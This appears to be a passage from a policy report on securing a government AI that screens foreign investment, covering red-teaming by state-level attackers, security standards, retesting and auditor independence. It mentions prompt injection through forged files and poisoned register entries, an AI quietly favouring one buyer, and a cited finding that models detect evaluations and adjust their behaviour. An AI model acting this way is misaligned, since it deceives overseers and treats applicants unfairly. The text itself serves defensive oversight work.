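No ordinary red team is nearly as capable as the strongest attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, techniques years ahead of public research, and access that their state has built up over decades.

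The cost of a single attack can also be misleading. The American research organisation RAND (2024) points out that states reuse their hacking tools, so each further attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A red team that copies only published attacks will therefore miss some of a state's methods.

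European banks already undergo a smaller version of such a test. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, the most important financial firms must let testers attack their live systems as real attackers would at least every three years, and the active attack must last at least 12 weeks. Twelve weeks is enough time to steal passwords and move through a network, but not to build a front company's reputation.

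The screening office can make up for some of this difference by giving its red team things a state could get, such as the model's weights, the full system prompt, one administrator's password and a front company with a ready-made five-year history. The testers then don't have to spend years and millions of dollars getting these themselves. They can test whether a state that already has all this can complete a sale, which is the most important question for the assurance case.

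The test should cover the whole process, from the application to the moment the permit takes effect. Only a few people should know about it, and one of them has to be able to stop the test before a real sale goes through. The testers also need a legal exemption to file false papers.

Engineers can estimate how much a red team missed by planting weaknesses for it to find. Suppose they plant ten, and the team finds six of them, along with nine that nobody knew about. If the unknown weaknesses were about as hard to find as the planted ones, the team found roughly 60% of them, which means there were about 15 and about six are still undiscovered. The number still undiscovered is probably higher, because engineers can plant only the kinds of weakness they can think of.

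Intelligence agencies have the most relevant skills, which is why Banerjee and Aarne want them to test AI developers. But an agency that finds a flaw in a widely used model may prefer to keep it secret and use it against other countries. The law should require the agency to tell the office about every flaw it finds. A small country without such an agency would have to ask an ally for help, and the ally would learn how to attack the office.

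### Tests made for chatbots

Most safety tests of language models measure whether a user can get a model to say something harmful or break one of its rules. An AI with authority can also fail while staying polite and following every rule. It might favour one buyer by asking its rivals for more paperwork, interpreting an ambiguous rule to its benefit, or taking longer over complaints about it. Each step looks harmless, so a test that scores answers one at a time would pass them all.

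*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to test one part of a system and draw conclusions about the whole. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a similar point about the vending-machine trials, attributing Claude's failure to its behaviour over the whole period rather than to a single wrong output.

The objection is right about what the tests miss, but they are still useful because a model that follows hidden instructions in a chat window will probably follow them in an office too. The tests should also measure how the institution treats people, such as whether identical buyers wait equally long, how many wrong decisions it issues before anyone notices, and how long it takes to undo them.

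A government could also begin with an institution whose failure would do little harm. A town might let an AI allocate garden plots under a short set of rules, invite residents to try to manipulate it, fix the weaknesses they exploit, and repeat the test. This would reveal flaws in the rules and appeals process that chat tests cannot find, but much less about espionage, because no foreign service would spend years attacking a system with so little at stake.

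*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can also detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Good results in any test may therefore not carry over to real cases.

### What existing schemes would certify

A government might hope to avoid all this by buying a certified system. Several schemes cover part of what the screening office needs.

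| Scheme | Binding? | Covers a public body? | Considers a hostile state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security levels for model weights | No | No, it is for AI developers | Yes, as a thief of weights |
| SL5 draft standard | No | No, it is for AI developers | Yes, including the strongest |
| AI Assurance Levels | No | No, they are for audits of AI developers | Mainly at the top level |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Yes, for US federal agencies | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
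| EU's NIS2 Directive | Yes, through national law | Central government, with security exemptions | Partly, as a source of pressure on suppliers |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Only for uses the act calls high-risk | It covers the attacks, whoever makes them |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The levels cover only theft. RAND deliberately left out the model's integrity, data poisoning and most prompt injection, so an office could reach the highest level and still approve the port because of a forged certificate. The levels are also irrelevant to a model that anyone can download.

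Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable set of levels for integrity. The SL5 draft, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, begins to fill this gap for the highest of the five levels. It covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and requires a network with no outside connections. Such a network may suit a company training a secret model, but the screening office has to accept files from strangers and search the web. The draft requires outside material to wait in isolation until automated checks and a human reviewer have cleared it. According to the draft, the best available checks aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

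RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is closer to the office's needs because it concerns trained models in use. It proposes buildings where hardware lets data flow in only one direction across certain boundaries and engineers mathematically check the most sensitive components. RAND says governments could build them now with proven technology, but with limited connections and fixed software. The office could have a separate system collect register entries and pass them inside. The AI would then be hard to tamper with, but false entries could mislead it as easily as before.

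Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor's conclusion depends on trusting the company, whereas RAND's levels describe how strong an attacker a system can resist. An audit at a high assurance level could therefore conclude with great confidence that a company's security is poor.

At level 1, auditors test a system for a few weeks and mostly take the company at its word, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. At level 2, they gather their own evidence over several months, for about $1 million or more, but still assume that the company isn't deceiving them. They would probably miss a long-running deception, such as an insider secretly making the system loyal to someone else. Level 3 would detect most concealment, and level 4 is meant to hold up even against well-funded, determined cheats. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that neither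 level 3 nor level 4 was feasible yet. They guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon.

They recommend that governments write audit requirements into their contracts. The screening office could demand level 2 from its supplier now. The office would then learn a good deal about the company that made the model but very little about itself.

Some general security standards bind public bodies. American federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the standards agency NIST that lists foreign intelligence services among the threats. In Europe, the NIS2 Directive sets security duties for central government but exempts bodies that work on national security, which might include the screening office. These rules help protect passwords, logs and suppliers, but they weren't written to test whether an AI would accept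 a false ownership certificate. In 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published security requirements for AI that address data poisoning and hidden instructions, but they are voluntary.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to resist manipulation. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their use. Where appropriate, their makers must also guard against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these requirements suit AI agents. They think robustness is closest to the real concern but hard to achieve, and that the act does little to address malicious misuse.

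These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates may get more time. The original act gave such systems until August 2030 if they were intended for public authorities.

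An AI that decides welfare claims would fall under Article 15. The screening office probably wouldn't, because the act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include screening foreign investment, and the act exempts systems used only for national security. Its government would have to write the same duties into the law that sets up the office.

### When to test again

An assurance case goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want certificates to lapse automatically when something important changes. The imaginary robotics company in Barrett and colleagues' trial limited its main claim to three months. If the company switched to a new version of the model, that version couldn't add code to the company's products until the team had checked it.

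The screening office could use a similar rule.

| Change | What to test again | How the office works meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Everything that depends on the model, including forged files, hidden instructions and bias by buyer's country | The old version continues if it is safe; otherwise people decide |
| New system prompt or criteria | Old cases, to see which decisions change | Under the old wording |
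| New data source, such as a foreign register | Who can write to it, and what a false, missing or booby-trapped entry does | Without the new source |
| New tool or permission | What a deceived agent could now do | Without the new tool |
| Incident | The claim that failed, other safeguards with the same weakness, and similar past approvals | People decide the kinds of case affected |
| Three months with no change | The newest known attacks | As before |

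The last row is there because attackers improve even when the office stays the same. A new data source also needs more attention than it usually gets. Whoever controls a newly added register can write text that the AI will read, though engineers may think of the register as a minor addition.

Retesting conflicts with the need to repair weaknesses quickly. If a full set of tests takes six weeks, the office has to choose between running a model with a known flaw and running one that nobody has tested. The US Food and Drug Administration partly solves this problem for medical devices by letting manufacturers agree in advance on a plan for changes after approval, as Rost describes. The office and its auditors could agree that certain small repairs need only a day of tests. An attacker would want to disguise a harmful change as one of these repairs, so the auditors should decide which changes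 qualify.

A hostile state could also exploit the tests by staging small incidents to keep the AI out of service. This is another reason to keep enough trained investigators to do the work without the AI. The incidents would then delay the decision on a permit but would not get the state the permit.

### Who is independent enough to judge

Almost everyone who understands the office has some interest in whether it is judged secure. The supplier wants to keep the contract, and the minister may have promised faster decisions. The agency that runs the AI may also have built it, as AKSHI did with Diella. Even the security service has an interest if it helped design the defences, or if it wants the office to approve or block particular buyers.

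Brundage and colleagues borrow rules from financial auditing. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and should wait for a period before moving between the audit firm and the company. No single client should provide too much of an audit firm's income, and other fields often set the limit at 10 or 15%. At the higher levels, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. The auditors also choose their own tests. For a public office, this means neither the ministry nor the supplier should hire the auditors, pay them or decide what they may examine.

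The national audit office could lead the audit, with a budget from parliament, and hire technical teams that change every few years. It would struggle to find them. Brundage and colleagues note that few people have the necessary skills, and that many of those own shares in AI companies. They suggest letting shareholders work on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. A small country may need foreign experts even for that. It could have them attack a test copy that contains invented files, so that they never see a real buyer's papers or learn the investigators' names.

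The red team shouldn't judge its own results either. Testers who failed to break in may say the office is secure when they ran out of time. The audit office should read their raw notes, including the ideas they never tried.

The auditors also need the power to act on what they find. If an update fails its tests a week before a large port sale, a minister will be tempted to approve the update anyway and fix it afterwards. The audit office should be able to suspend the AI's authority on its own and leave the investigators to decide the case. The minister could challenge the suspension in court, but it would stay in force until the court ruled.
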